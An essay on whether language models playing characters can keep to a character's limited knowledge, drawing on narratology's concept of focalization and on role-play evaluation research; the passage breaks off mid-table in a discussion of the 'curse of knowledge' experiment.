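# Can language models hold a bounded epistemic perspective without leaking their own knowledge?

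## Why a model that plays a character knows more than the character

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. One common use is role play, in which the model speaks as a character, such as a historical figure, a shopkeeper in a game, a pupil or a customer. In *Character-LLM*, an early attempt to train models for role play, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) made a separate model for each of nine figures, among them Julius Caesar, Beethoven and Hermione Granger, and trained each to be baffled by some questions. In their example, a person from ancient Rome should be confused when asked how to write Python, a programming language. A language model playing the Roman may start coding, because its training text covered far more than any one person knows.

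Shao and colleagues named the problem "character hallucination". Hallucination usually means producing a confident falsehood, but the Roman's program may run correctly, even though no Roman could have written it. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) also use the term in *CHARM*, a set of test questions about 40 real and fictional characters, for replies that go beyond what the character could plausibly know, such as a historical figure's explanation of a modern invention. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build characters from novels and use the term "factual overreach", which is arguably better because the facts are true.

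### How role play works

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model plays a character. From the text so far, w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. To turn this into a conversation, a developer puts a preamble in front, like the opening of a play script, with a short description of the part, some sample dialogue and a cue for the next speaker. The most plausible continuation is then the kind of thing that someone who fits the description would say.

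The description of a character can be as short as "You are a mathematician," an example from *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field. The character or kind of person that a model speaks as, whether by instruction or by training, is usually called a persona. The survey distinguishes personas that stand for a group, such as mathematicians; personas of well-known figures, real or invented; and personas that developers build from one individual's own data. These kinds can overlap, as in a Socrates who gives one user philosophy lessons. He is an ancient Greek philosopher and a well-known figure, and he adapts to that user.

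Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the helpful assistant in a commercial chatbot is also a persona, which developers draw out and refine in a later phase of training. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in a story. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the character believes or wants, but it is much less clear that the model believes or wants anything. When people say that a model "knows" Python, they can mean only that the right prompt will get it to produce correct Python.

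A model writing a story often has information that a character in it lacks. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The reader knows that David has wanted the same job for months and that Linda doesn't know this. To continue the story well, the model has to let David's ambition shape his actions without having Linda speak as if she knew about it.

Shanahan and colleagues call the model, together with the software that samples from it, a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. They say the simulator's capacity is "at least the sum" of the capacities of all the simulacra it can produce. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can produce both the Roman and a Python tutor, so the program playing the Roman can also do whatever the tutor can. But the model doesn't know everything a real person in the character's place would. A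 real villager knows which neighbour keeps a bad-tempered dog, while a model playing the villager has to make such details up.

A human actor who studied the part of Caesar could list what Caesar knew. Shanahan and colleagues think the model is closer to an improviser, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to "think of an object" does not settle on one unless it writes the object down in hidden notes. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object. Presumably, when a model plays Caesar, there is likewise no list of what he knows, and each reply settles a little more of it.

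### Parametric and contextual knowledge

A model can draw on two kinds of knowledge when it replies. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as what a model acquires in training and carries in its weights. Contextual knowledge is what the model can read in its current input, such as a scene description, the chat so far or documents fetched by a search step. When a model playing a Roman knows Python, that knowledge is parametric. If the prompt mentions that the senator at the door has a knife under his toga, the model's knowledge of the knife is contextual.

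It can be hard to tell whether a reply drew on the prompt or on the model's own knowledge, and some researchers judge by the output alone. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies content as contextual if the input entails it and as parametric otherwise. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts inventions as parametric knowledge, and it counts a fact the model learned in training as contextual if the fact also appears in the prompt.

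When a model plays a character from a famous book, the same fact is often in both the prompt and the model's weights. Tang and colleagues give the example of Inspector Lestrade, who should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade was not there. The deduction can reach Lestrade through the prompt, because many role-playing systems look up passages from a memory of the whole book and paste them in. It can also come from the weights of a model trained on Conan Doyle.

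Neither source comes divided up by character. Training adjusts the weights to predict text by a huge number of people, and the text carries no label for what each writer knew. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution that such training aims at as a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's hidden state, including beliefs and goals. A model that matched this formula would in effect guess from c what sort of person is speaking, and then speak as that person. This gives some reason for optimism, because the people who wrote the training text were themselves ignorant of most things, and predicting them well means reproducing their ignorance. But the data don't record z, so the model has to infer it from c, and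 a few lines about a Roman leave much of z uncertain. The training text also contains nothing written by a Roman who had been asked about Python.

Sometimes a model's own knowledge stops where the character's does. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Such a model may name France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions, and it can convincingly play a fan from 2018 because it doesn't know of a later winner. Playing a Roman is harder. Han and colleagues point out that a model may have facts in its parameters that the character should not have, so faithful role play requires recognizing where the character's knowledge stops and suppressing whatever lies beyond it.

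The input isn't divided by character either. In P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the model conditions on the whole text so far, including sentences that a character has not heard. A developer can add a note that the servant did not hear a certain sentence, but the model still reads the sentence. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, explains how the model gets information that the character lacks. (The title borrows psychologists' name for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.) Games and simulations keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and pass it to a model that speaks as one character at a time.

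A developer can separate some of what the model knows from what the character knows by controlling the model's input. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to stage a conversation. In one, a single model receives both characters' secrets and private goals and writes the whole dialogue. In the other, each character has its own agent, a separate run of a model with only that character's information. One scene is the sale of an antique chair, with an asking price of $100 and a buyer who hopes to pay $80. The single model has the buyer's $80 target in its input when it writes the seller's lines, whereas the seller's own agent does not. Separate agents therefore keep one character's private information out of the other's input, but they don't remove knowledge stored in the model's weights, so two agents that run on the same model both keep its knowledge of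 Python, for example.

### Facts, words and skills

A bounded perspective consists only of the facts, words and skills available to one character at one moment. A model can stay within the facts the character knows and still use words or skills the character lacks.

Suppose that a lady reads a letter from her bank, burns it and rings for tea. The servant who brings the tray did not see the letter. If the cook asks what is wrong upstairs, the servant can report the lady's pale face and the smell of burnt paper, and can guess at the cause, but cannot mention the bank. The servant also should not start hiding the silver from creditors, because a character's actions can reveal a fact just as speech can. If the lady confides in the servant an hour later, the servant can then talk about the bank.

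Working out what the servant could know takes some care, because people know many things they never witnessed. Tang and colleagues let a character know a fact if the character took part in the event, observed it, or belongs to an organisation in which the fact is public, or if the fact is common knowledge in the story's world. In their test questions, they define this knowledge as of a given point in the narrative.

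A model can leave a character's perspective through its choice of words, even when it gives away no secret. Suppose a four-year-old watches a man with a monocle come into a shop. The child can see the monocle as well as any adult can, but doesn't know the word for it and might say "He's got a glass on one eye." A model that writes "monocle" in the child's voice is using its own vocabulary.

A character may also lack a skill that the model has. Suppose the model plays a pupil who cannot yet regroup in subtraction, that is, exchange a ten for ten ones. The pupil is likely to answer 26 to 52 − 38, because they take the smaller digit from the larger in each column (8 − 2 and 5 − 3). A pupil who regrouped and got 14 would have a skill that the part rules out. A character who doesn't know a fact can say "I don't know", but a missing skill often leads to a particular wrong answer. The model has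 to give that wrong answer although it can do the sum, and then make the same mistake on the next problem.

The Roman is short of all three, having never heard of Python, having no word for a computer and being unable to program one.

### Who depends on the limit

Games and fiction are the obvious uses for characters with limited knowledge. Zhang names deduction games, stealth games and simulations of how information spreads. A stealth game is pointless if the guard walks straight to the player's hiding place because the position was in the prompt. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, add tutoring and companionship, and cite a May 2025 report that credited Character.AI with over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. Not all of those users will care whether a character's knowledge is limited, since someone who wants company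 may not mind if a Roman character can write code.

The limit matters more in teacher training. A trainee who practises on a simulated pupil needs the pupil to stay wrong until the explanation is good enough. If the pupil gets the right answer after the first vague hint, the trainee learns that vague hints work.

Kang and colleagues describe two further uses. The first is in social science, where researchers have models fill in questionnaires and take part in studies in place of people. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, tested such synthetic respondents for the Pew Research Center. A model simulating someone with no interest in politics should not know the details of a tax bill. The second use is the simulated user, a model that chats with an assistant so that developers need not recruit people for every round of testing. A simulated customer who already knows that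 the router needs new firmware will describe the fault too well, and the assistant will look better than it is. Some developers also train assistants on these conversations, and Kang and colleagues note that the quality of the training signal then depends on how faithful the simulated user is.

Role play also interests researchers who study theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to others and use them to predict behaviour. A typical test is a story about someone who missed an event, followed by a question about what that person now believes. Role play requires the same ability, but the model has to speak as the person who missed the event instead of answering a question about them.

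### Leaks and over-suppression

The question for all these uses is whether a model that knows so much can speak, judge and act from what one limited person knows. It can fail in two ways. A leak occurs when something the character could not know affects the character's words, judgements or actions. The servant who mentions the bank is a clear example, although a servant could also make a lucky guess, so a single reply seldom shows whether the model leaked. Over-suppression occurs when the model withholds what the character does know, as with a servant who noticed no smell of smoke, or a Roman who is as baffled by a question about aqueducts as by one about Python.

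A model can easily answer fewer questions beyond its character's knowledge by also refusing more that the character could answer, or the reverse, so some tests penalise both faults. The scoring rules in *MOA* (2025), a work on training role-playing agents, give zero for either one. Tang and colleagues ask both kinds of question and combine the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. With equal numbers of each kind, a model that is right on 90 per cent of the questions it should refuse and 10 per cent of those it should answer scores 18, where a plain average would give 50.

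## Focalization: how narratology describes restricted knowledge

Novelists often follow a character who knows only part of the story, and they have to decide how much more than that character the reader may learn. Narratologists, who study storytelling, call this restriction focalization. The focal character is the one whose knowledge and perception set the limit. The French theorist Gérard Genette set out the idea in *Narrative Discourse* (1972), a study of Proust. He also named two ways of breaking the restriction, which closely resemble the leak and over-suppression.

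### Who sees and who speaks

Genette thought that earlier critics had confused two questions, "who sees?" and "who speaks?". Dr Watson is a character in the stories he tells about Sherlock Holmes, while Agatha Christie tells Hercule Poirot's cases from outside the story, but in both cases the reader sees the detective from the outside. Ishmael narrates *Moby-Dick* as "I" and Strether in Henry James's *The Ambassadors* is always "he", but each is the focal character of his book.

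For the kinds of focalization, Genette took over a scheme from the critic Tzvetan Todorov, who compared what the narrator says with what the character knows:

- Zero focalization (Narrator > Character): the narrator says more than any character knows, as in the classical novel with an all-knowing narrator.
- Internal focalization (Narrator = Character): the narrator says only what a given character knows.
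- External focalization (Narrator < Character): the narrator says less than the character knows. In Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" the reader hears two people talk and never learns their thoughts.

Internal focalization can stay with one character, as it nearly always does in James's *What Maisie Knew*, about a small girl whose parents fight over her. It can also move between characters, as when *Madame Bovary* goes from Charles to Emma and back to Charles, or present the same event through several characters, as novels in letters do. A restriction need not hold for a whole book. Flaubert stays close to his characters' perspectives for most of *Madame Bovary*, but he narrates the closed carriage scene from outside, through an onlooker who doesn't know what is happening inside.

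Genette borrowed a practical test for internal focalization from Roland Barthes, which is to change "he" or "she" to "I" and see whether anything else has to change. "James Bond saw a man in his fifties" passes. A sentence in which the clink of ice cubes seemed to give Bond an idea fails, because people don't say that something seemed to give them an idea. The test is of little use for a chatbot in role play, because its replies are already in the first person.

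### Paralepsis and paralipsis

A narrator may briefly depart from the chosen restriction without giving it up. Genette uses the term paralepsis for giving more information than the restriction permits. James does this in *What Maisie Knew* when he reports a thought that Maisie cannot know, in which her mother foresees a day when she will enjoy hurling the child at her father more than snatching her away.

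The opposite departure is paralipsis, in which the narrator withholds information that the restriction permits. Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* follows the murderer's thoughts but leaves out his memory of the murder. Stendhal's *Armance*, on the usual reading, never mentions the impotence that its hero must think about constantly.

Paralepsis concerns only information on the page, whereas a leak can also affect what a character does. The two also differ in who sets the norm. Genette takes it from the text itself, and "textual coherence and narrative tonality" matter more to him than whether anyone could have found out the information. Niederhoff (2011), in *Focalization*, an entry in an online handbook of narratology, reports Dan Shen's objection that this criterion reduces to measuring whether the normal or the deviant portion of the text is longer. Shen appeals instead to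 a general standard of legitimacy, but Niederhoff finds that this standard rests on arbitrary assumptions about what first-person narrators can know.

Shen's worry is serious for role play. If a model leaked its own knowledge in every reply, the text would still be coherent, and by Genette's criterion there would be no restriction to break. An evaluator therefore has to take the limit on the character's knowledge from the prompt or the scene, before the model has written anything.

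Genette also separates the information in a passage from the reader's interpretation of it. Maisie sees and hears things that she doesn't understand but an adult reader understands at once. The distinction matters for scoring because the servant who mentions burnt paper has not leaked the bank's letter, even if a user who knows about the letter can connect the two.

### The dispute over the definition

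Many textbooks treat Todorov's comparisons as definitions. Stühring and Köppe (2016), in *Two approaches to defining internal, external, and zero-focalization*, argue that as definitions they fail. Their shortest argument has three premises:

1. If the narrator says less than the character knows, the passage has external focalization.
2. If the narrator says nothing beyond what the character knows, the passage has internal focalization.
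3. A narrator who says less than the character knows says nothing beyond what the character knows.

Therefore, every passage with external focalization also has internal focalization. Hemingway's story, which reveals neither character's thoughts, would count as told from inside one character's mind.

No story would qualify if a defender took the equals sign strictly and required the narrator to say exactly what the character knows. The character knows that one plus one is two, that one plus two is three, and so on, and no narrator lists all of that. Stühring and Köppe use the same fact to argue that most passages with internal focalization would also have external focalization. A narrator who keeps to a character's knowledge still leaves most of it out, and so says less than the character knows, which is the definition of external focalization.

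A further argument concerns the word "know", since people can believe falsehoods but cannot know them. Some narratives give the reader only what a mistaken character believes, and Stühring and Köppe name Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* as an example. Such narratives are clear cases of internal focalization, but the definition excludes them because they contain false statements, which the character cannot know. The same problem would arise with a simulated pupil who says that 52 − 38 is 26. That answer is part of the pupil's perspective, but the pupil doesn't know it, because it is false.

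These arguments seem to me decisive against the formulas as definitions. 

They still allow the formulas to be used as a rule of thumb, and Klauk and Köppe (2011), in *Puzzles and Problems for the Theory of Focalization*, accept that even such loose formulas help interpret a text.

Stühring and Köppe prefer to define focalization by the information the reader gets. In internal focalization, the reader learns only what a particular character believes, pretends to believe, thinks, hopes, fears and so on. In external focalization, the reader gets no explicit information about what that character believes, thinks, sees or hears. In zero focalization, neither constraint applies. The definitions are relative to a character, so they cover a case that Genette had noticed. At the start of *Around the World in Eighty Days*, Jules Verne shows Phileas Fogg from outside, through the eyes of his puzzled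 servant Passepartout, so the passage has external focalization relative to Fogg and internal focalization relative to Passepartout.

Stühring and Köppe find three problems with their own proposal. The first concerns an example in which Peter examines a vase with a magnifying glass, and the next sentence describes dots of paint too small for the naked eye. That sentence plainly gives Peter's view, but it also tells the reader about the vase. They reply that the reader learns directly only what Peter sees, and infers from it what the vase is like. The second problem is that most passages reveal nothing about most characters' minds because those characters don't appear. Stühring and Köppe therefore add that a passage must be about the character. The third is that adding "he thought" to the sentence about the dots arguably moves the reader outside Peter's mind, though the content stays the same.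 They offer several possible answers to this without choosing one. They also concede that their definitions remain vague and that applying them often requires interpretation.

Their definition withstands the objections to Todorov's formulas, but it cannot identify a leak by itself. If a model playing a Roman explains Python, one could say that the reader is still learning only what this Roman believes, and that this Roman happens to know Python. A novelist may decide what is in a character's mind, but in role play someone has to establish that independently of the reply, from history, the source novel or a record of the scene.

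### Information and point of view

Genette regarded focalization as a new name for what critics had called point of view. Niederhoff thinks the two differ, and takes an example from Andreas Kablitz. A novel may open by stating who a woman is, whom she married and how long she has lived in the town. She knows all of this, but nobody would call the passage her point of view, because it does not present events as she perceives, feels and judges them at a particular moment. Niederhoff would keep both terms, using focalization for the selection of information and point of view for the rendering of subjective experience. Klauk and Köppe suspect that his two definitions mean much the same thing.

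Whichever terms are right, a model playing the woman in the example could easily pass every test of what she knows and still sound like an entry in a parish register.

*More Aspects of Focalization* (Jahn, 1999) widens the concept of focalization to include thinking. Genette had later replaced "who sees?" with "who perceives?", but Jahn points out that this still leaves out thought. He asks whose affect, perception or conceptualization orients the text. Perception includes memories, dreams and hallucinations, and conceptualization includes voice and style. This partly undoes Genette's separation of seeing from speaking, since word choice can now show whose perspective a passage follows.

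Jahn also treats focalization as a matter of degree. It is strict when everything comes from one viewpoint at a definite place and time, as in the opening of *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, where a man lies on the forest floor and looks down at a road. It is ambient when the viewpoint moves or several people share it. Weak focalization has an object of attention but no viewpoint, and zero focalization has neither. Jahn's example of zero focalization is a page of Beckett on which three frogs croak at fixed intervals. Genette uses the same term for narration by an all-knowing narrator who can enter any mind, so an evaluator who uses it needs to specify which meaning they intend.

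### Maisie, Pip and Nick Carraway

Genette considers *What Maisie Knew* an even better example of internal focalization than *The Ambassadors*, although James's sentences are far beyond what a small girl could say. *Perspective*, in the Living Handbook of Narratology, describes the novel as giving what Maisie knew but not how she spoke. It contrasts this with the opening of Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, which calls a father's monocle "a glass" and his beard "a hairy face" because his small son lacks the adult words. Wolf Schmid explains the difference by dividing perspective into space, time, ideology, language and perception. All five agree in Joyce's opening, but in James the language is the narrator's while the perceptions are the child's. Roger Fowler objects that language can't be separated from the other four.

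The division can occur within a single sentence. Klauk and Köppe cite one in which James describes a comparison between Maisie's liking for her governess and her liking for her father. Maisie could not have put this comparison to herself, but James writes "papa", which is her word. A narrator can mix adult thoughts with a child's words without fault. If a model speaks as Maisie, however, the reader has no narrator to credit with adult words, so the model must keep to her vocabulary as well as her knowledge.

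An older narrator describing a younger self poses a different problem. In Proust, the adolescent Marcel notices a stranger staring at him in the seaside town of Balbec. The mature Marcel, narrating decades later, knows that the man was the Baron de Charlus and what the stare meant. Genette points out that "I" refers to two people with different information, and that keeping to the boy's view is as artificial in the first person as in the third. First-person narration itself limits the narrator only to what he knows at the time of writing. A remark such as "I have learned since" is therefore not a paralepsis, and one could even count the narrator's silence about what he later learned as a paralipsis.

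In *Great Expectations*, the adult Pip recalls how, as a small orphan, he imagined his dead relatives from the shape of their tombstones. He tells this in elaborate, ironic prose that no child would use. Niederhoff thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the boy is the focal character here, because the passage wavers between the boy's experience and the man's knowledge.

Genette notes that when people tell of events as they happen, as in a diary or a letter, the narrator and the character have practically the same information. Most role play works this way. A character chatting in the middle of a scene has no hindsight, because no later self is narrating, unless the prompt asks for memories.

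Nick Carraway, the narrator of *The Great Gatsby*, reports a night-time conversation between Michaelis and Wilson at which he was not present, including even the sound of beetles against the light. Ishmael, in *Moby-Dick*, likewise reports what Captain Ahab says alone in his cabin. Genette's extreme case is Proust's account of the last thoughts of the writer Bergotte, who dies before he can tell them to anyone. Genette concludes that only an omniscient novelist could supply them.

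Vujošević and Vukotić (2023), in *The Paraleptic Effect*, argue that there are no true paradoxes here. A paradox would need a narrator who knows more than any character could and who is also one of the characters. They consider three ways out:

- Someone else is speaking. They find this unconvincing for these books, whose narrators present themselves as the writers.
- The narrator had an ordinary source. Michaelis could have told Nick about the conversation, and Ahab's cabin had a thin door.
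- The narrator is using a storyteller's licence. Building on work by Paul Dawson, they suggest that Nick's account has an unspoken "it probably went something like this" in front of it.

The ordinary source is plausible for Nick. It is strained for Bergotte, who dies in a public gallery, where Vujošević and Vukotić suggest he may have murmured his thoughts within earshot of other visitors. If any conceivable way of learning a fact is enough, almost nothing counts as paralepsis, and an equally generous evaluator could excuse almost any leak. A stricter rule would require the scene to show how the narrator learned the fact, for example by having Michaelis talk to Nick.

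Proust's narrator also states things he cannot know in a subtler way, by putting "perhaps" or "as if" in front of them. The critic Marcel Muller called such words "the alibis of the novelist". Genette answers that Proust often offers several guesses at once. When a lift operator doesn't reply, for example, the narrator lists eight possible reasons, which leave the reader no better informed. This suggests a way to judge a model's hedged replies when it plays a character such as a servant. If the servant wonders whether the lady has had news of a death, a quarrel or a debt, the range of guesses shows ignorance. But if the servant says "perhaps the bank has written" every time the scene is run, the model is probably drawing on the letter.

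### Questions for an evaluator

Most experimental papers on role play do not cite narratology, so applying these distinctions to language models is an interpretation. An evaluator who applies them has four questions to answer before calling a reply a leak: whose knowledge sets the limit, at what point in the story, who is speaking, and whether going beyond the limit is a fault or a convention the task allows.

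Suppose a model plays Pip and the user asks who is paying for him to live as a gentleman. As a boy, Pip does not know he will become a gentleman. As a young man in London, he is sure that the money comes from Miss Havisham, a rich recluse. The older Pip who narrates the novel knows that it came from Magwitch, a convict he once helped. A prompt that says only "You are Pip" permits any of these answers. If the evaluator has the young man in mind, the right answer is "Miss Havisham", even though it is false, and "Magwitch" is a leak. Tang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by naming a point in the narrative.

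When a scene has several characters, each line of dialogue is limited to what its speaker knows. In the sale of the antique chair, the buyer's target price may shape the buyer's lines but not the seller's. If the user asks for a chapter about the sale, the speaker is a narrator, who may be free to report both people's plans.

What counts as licence depends on the purpose. Someone who asks Nick Carraway for a good story about that night will expect him to invent some dialogue. In a detective game where the player asks Nick what he saw, the same dialogue would be false testimony.

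### Recognising focalization in other people's prose

Models can identify a restriction in a finished text fairly well. In *Says Who?*, Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 256 paragraphs from 16 Stephen King novels as internal, external or zero focalization. Agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 in the first round and 0.65 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One difficult sentence said that a girl "could see" marks on a tree, which could be her view or an observer's. The researchers settled the disagreements and tested 17 models and simpler classifiers against the resulting labels.

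GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best, with an average F1 score of 84.79 per cent. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Hicke and colleagues call this performance comparable to that of trained annotators. The comparison is loose because alpha measures agreement among the annotators, while F1 measures the model's agreement with the settled labels. GPT-4o was also consistent, with an alpha of 0.94 across three runs and 0.74 across six wordings of the prompt.

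GPT-4o did much worse on zero focalization, in which the narrator moves freely among several minds, than its average score suggests. It scored about 89 on internal focalization and 85 on external, but only 36 on zero, which was rare in the sample. A simple classifier that used little more than word counts scored 72 overall without finding any zero cases. A program that checks stories for leaks would need to detect this movement between minds.

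Newer models do better on a related task. Alam, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *FocalLens*, built a tool that charts focalization across a novel, and tested ten models on 300 paragraphs from *Ulysses*, *Persuasion*, *The Metamorphosis* and "The Yellow Wallpaper". They labelled about 1,000 pairs of a paragraph and a character for internal and external focalization, and for whether the passage brought out perception, psychology or ideology. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.717, GPT-5 0.789 and GPT-5.6 0.831. These scores are not comparable with those of Hicke and colleagues, because they average all categories equally, whereas Hicke and colleagues weight categories by size. Alam and colleagues also left out zero focalization, the category on which GPT-4o had done worst.

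The researchers acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with labels that two of them drew up. Four literary scholars they interviewed knew the concept but found it hard to apply systematically, and all said that the choice between internal and external focalization depends on the reader's interpretation.

Recognising a restriction and writing within it are different tasks. When a model labels a paragraph of King, the novelist has already decided what to leave out, whereas a model that plays a character has to leave out facts that are in its own prompt or weights. The labels would also be hard to apply to role-play. In *Says Who?*, Hicke and colleagues told the annotators and the models to count speech in quotation marks as external focalization, but Klauk and Köppe regard a character's own speech as the most immediate expression of that character's point of view. Under the *Says Who?*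 rule, a role-play reply that consisted only of quoted speech would be external whether or not it contained a leak.

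## What counts as a leak, and how well people avoid one

When a model plays a servant who doesn't know where an object is hidden, the servant may still name the right place by chance. A tester can check for this by moving the object without changing what the servant knows, then running the scene many times. If the servant's answers change to match the object's new location, the model is using information the servant doesn't have.

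Zhang uses pairs of scenes like this for facts in the prompt. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to facts from training in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* They ask simulated survey respondents to rate real items, such as food supplements, and made-up counterparts.

### An exact criterion

Let a be everything the character can access at a given moment, h the hidden fact, and Y the model's reply, including anything the character does. The model does not leak h if

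P(Y | a, h) = P(Y | a, h′)

for every other fact h′ that is compatible with a, that is, every alternative that could be true for all the character can tell. This is a statement of what the paired experiments have in common, and the experimenters do not all put it this way. Computer scientists use a very similar condition, called probabilistic noninterference, to check whether a program keeps secrets. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains in applying it to AI agents, two inputs that look the same to an observer must give that observer the same distribution of results.

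Suppose a lady hides a letter while her butler is in the cellar. She tells him it is in either the library or the conservatory, and he knows she spends most evenings in the library. The prompt includes the letter's actual location. An inspector asks the butler where to look. The tester writes one version of the scene with the letter in the library and a counterfactual twin with it in the conservatory, and runs each 100 times.

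If the butler says "the library" in 70 runs of each version, he is guessing from the lady's habits. He is right 70 times in the library version and 30 times in the other, which is half the time overall. Any butler whose answers don't depend on the letter's location will score one half, however strongly he favours one room. A tester who had run only the library version would have seen 70 right answers and might have suspected a leak.

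Suppose he says "the library" in 90 of 100 runs when the letter is there and in 40 of 100 when it is not. He is right in 75 per cent of all runs, and the size of the leak is the gap of 50 percentage points. A small gap means little by itself, since a difference like 70 versus 64 could easily arise by chance in samples of this size.

The tester has to be careful about what changes between the versions. If the butler noticed wet soil on the lady's shoes, he has a good reason to say "the conservatory". The soil is part of a, so it must appear in both versions. If the tester leaves it out of the library version, the butler's answers will differ even though he used only what he saw.

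With free text, the tester also has to choose what to compare. A tester who only counts which room the butler names will miss a leak that appears only in his tone. The criterion also doesn't cover words the character wouldn't know, because a model that says "monocle" in a small child's voice will do so whatever the hidden fact is.

### Leaks without a statement

The butler leaks by statement if he tells the inspector which room the letter is in because the prompt gave it. He leaks by action if he says "I couldn't say, sir" in every run but then dusts whichever room has the letter in it. Zhang also found leaks by action, since changing the hidden fact changed where characters chose to search.

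A character or narrator can leak a fact even by denying it. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, turned the plots of 100 films into interactive stories, in which a model narrates and the player takes the part of one character. They restricted each story to what that character could know at the time. In the *Toy Story* game, a ledger of facts recorded that Woody and the other toys did not yet know of Buzz Lightyear. The narrator wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear." This is true, but it tells a player who hasn't seen the film to expect a Buzz Lightyear. If the new toy had a different name, the narrator would presumably have used that name instead, so the sentence depends on the hidden fact. The ledger was also in the narrator's prompt, so the note about the toys' ignorance itself gave the model the name.

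In a similar case from *Halloween*, Laurie calls out to ask whether Michael is there before she is supposed to know about him, then tells herself she imagined it. Ma and colleagues put these cases in the same category as one in which Indiana Jones complains about snakes before the plot has revealed his fear of them. His complaint spoils a surprise for the audience, but Jones knows what he is afraid of, so it is not a leak by the criterion above.

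A denial is harmless if someone else raised the subject. If the inspector asks whether the letter is in the library, the butler can say "Not to my knowledge, sir" without revealing anything, as long as he would say it just as often if the letter were in the conservatory.

A model may also leak a secret by avoiding it too carefully. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote short stories with a secret in their prompt. Frontier models wrote either toward the secret or away from it, and a guesser who allowed for the avoidance could partly recover the secret.

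The same thing can happen with a simulated pupil. Suppose the pupil hasn't studied for a 20-question quiz with four options per question, and the prompt includes the answer key. A pupil who guesses should get about a quarter of the questions right, and would get all 20 wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the model's pupil regularly gets all 20 wrong, the model is probably using the key to avoid the right answers. The tester can check by changing the key, which shouldn't affect the pupil's choices if the model isn't using it.

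This check can't be used for arithmetic, because nobody can change the answer to 52 − 38. A simulated pupil may also have a misconception that reliably produces wrong answers, such as always taking the smaller digit from the larger. But that pupil should get 67 − 24 right, because it needs no regrouping. If the pupil gets that wrong too, the model is picking wrong answers instead of following the misconception.

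### Why silence is not enough

A butler who answers every question with "I couldn't say, sir" or talks only about the weather satisfies the criterion. But if he watched the lady hide the letter and has no reason to protect her, he should tell the inspector where it is, so his silence would be over-suppression. Zhang therefore includes scenes in which the character has the information, and counts how often characters use it.

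A character can also leak a secret by declining to answer. Suppose the butler guesses freely when the letter is in the conservatory but declines to guess when it is in the library. An inspector who noticed this pattern could infer from his refusal that the letter is in the library. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, systems that track secrets in software usually enforce only a weaker condition, which lets a secret affect whether a program finishes but nothing else. The butler would pass a role-play test that similarly let the secret affect whether a character answers.

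### Three senses of not knowing

When a model plays someone who doesn't know a fact, this can mean three different things:

- The model lacks the fact, which is in neither its prompt nor its weights.
- The model has the fact but does not use it, so its replies meet the criterion.
- The model only says that it doesn't know, while the fact still affects what it says or does.

Lee and colleagues found the last of these in simulated respondents. The respondents denied knowing a real item but still rated it differently from its made-up counterpart, so asking a character what it knows is a poor test of whether it leaks.

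Which of these is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone who chats with a Roman character for company may be satisfied if he says he has never heard of Python. A survey researcher needs more, because the data are the respondent's ratings, not their remarks about what they know. A guard in a stealth game may never speak, so all that matters is whether the player's hidden position affects where the guard walks.

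You can't tell from replies alone whether a model lacks a fact or has it and never uses it. The difference doesn't matter for most games and simulations, but it does if users will try hard to extract the fact. If the fact is a password that wins a prize, for example, a model that has it may reveal it in response to a prompt that nobody tested. The difference also matters when a leak would be hard to detect. Similarly, medical researchers often keep doctors from learning which patients received the placebo, because they don't trust doctors to ignore that information.

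### What adults do when they reason about someone else

People also find it hard to ignore what they know. In the best-known experiment on adults, from *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007), 155 college students read a picture story about a girl called Vicki. There are four containers, and Vicki puts her violin in the blue one and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Some students read that the violin was now in the red container, some that it was in the purple one, and some only that it was in "another container". They all estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

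Vicki saw none of this, and the containers end up in the same places in every version. Where the violin went should therefore make no difference to the estimates. These were the averages, in per cent:

| Where the students read that the violin went | Blue | Red | Purple | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "another container" | 71 | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| the red container | 59 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| the purple container | 73 | 19 | 6 | 3 |

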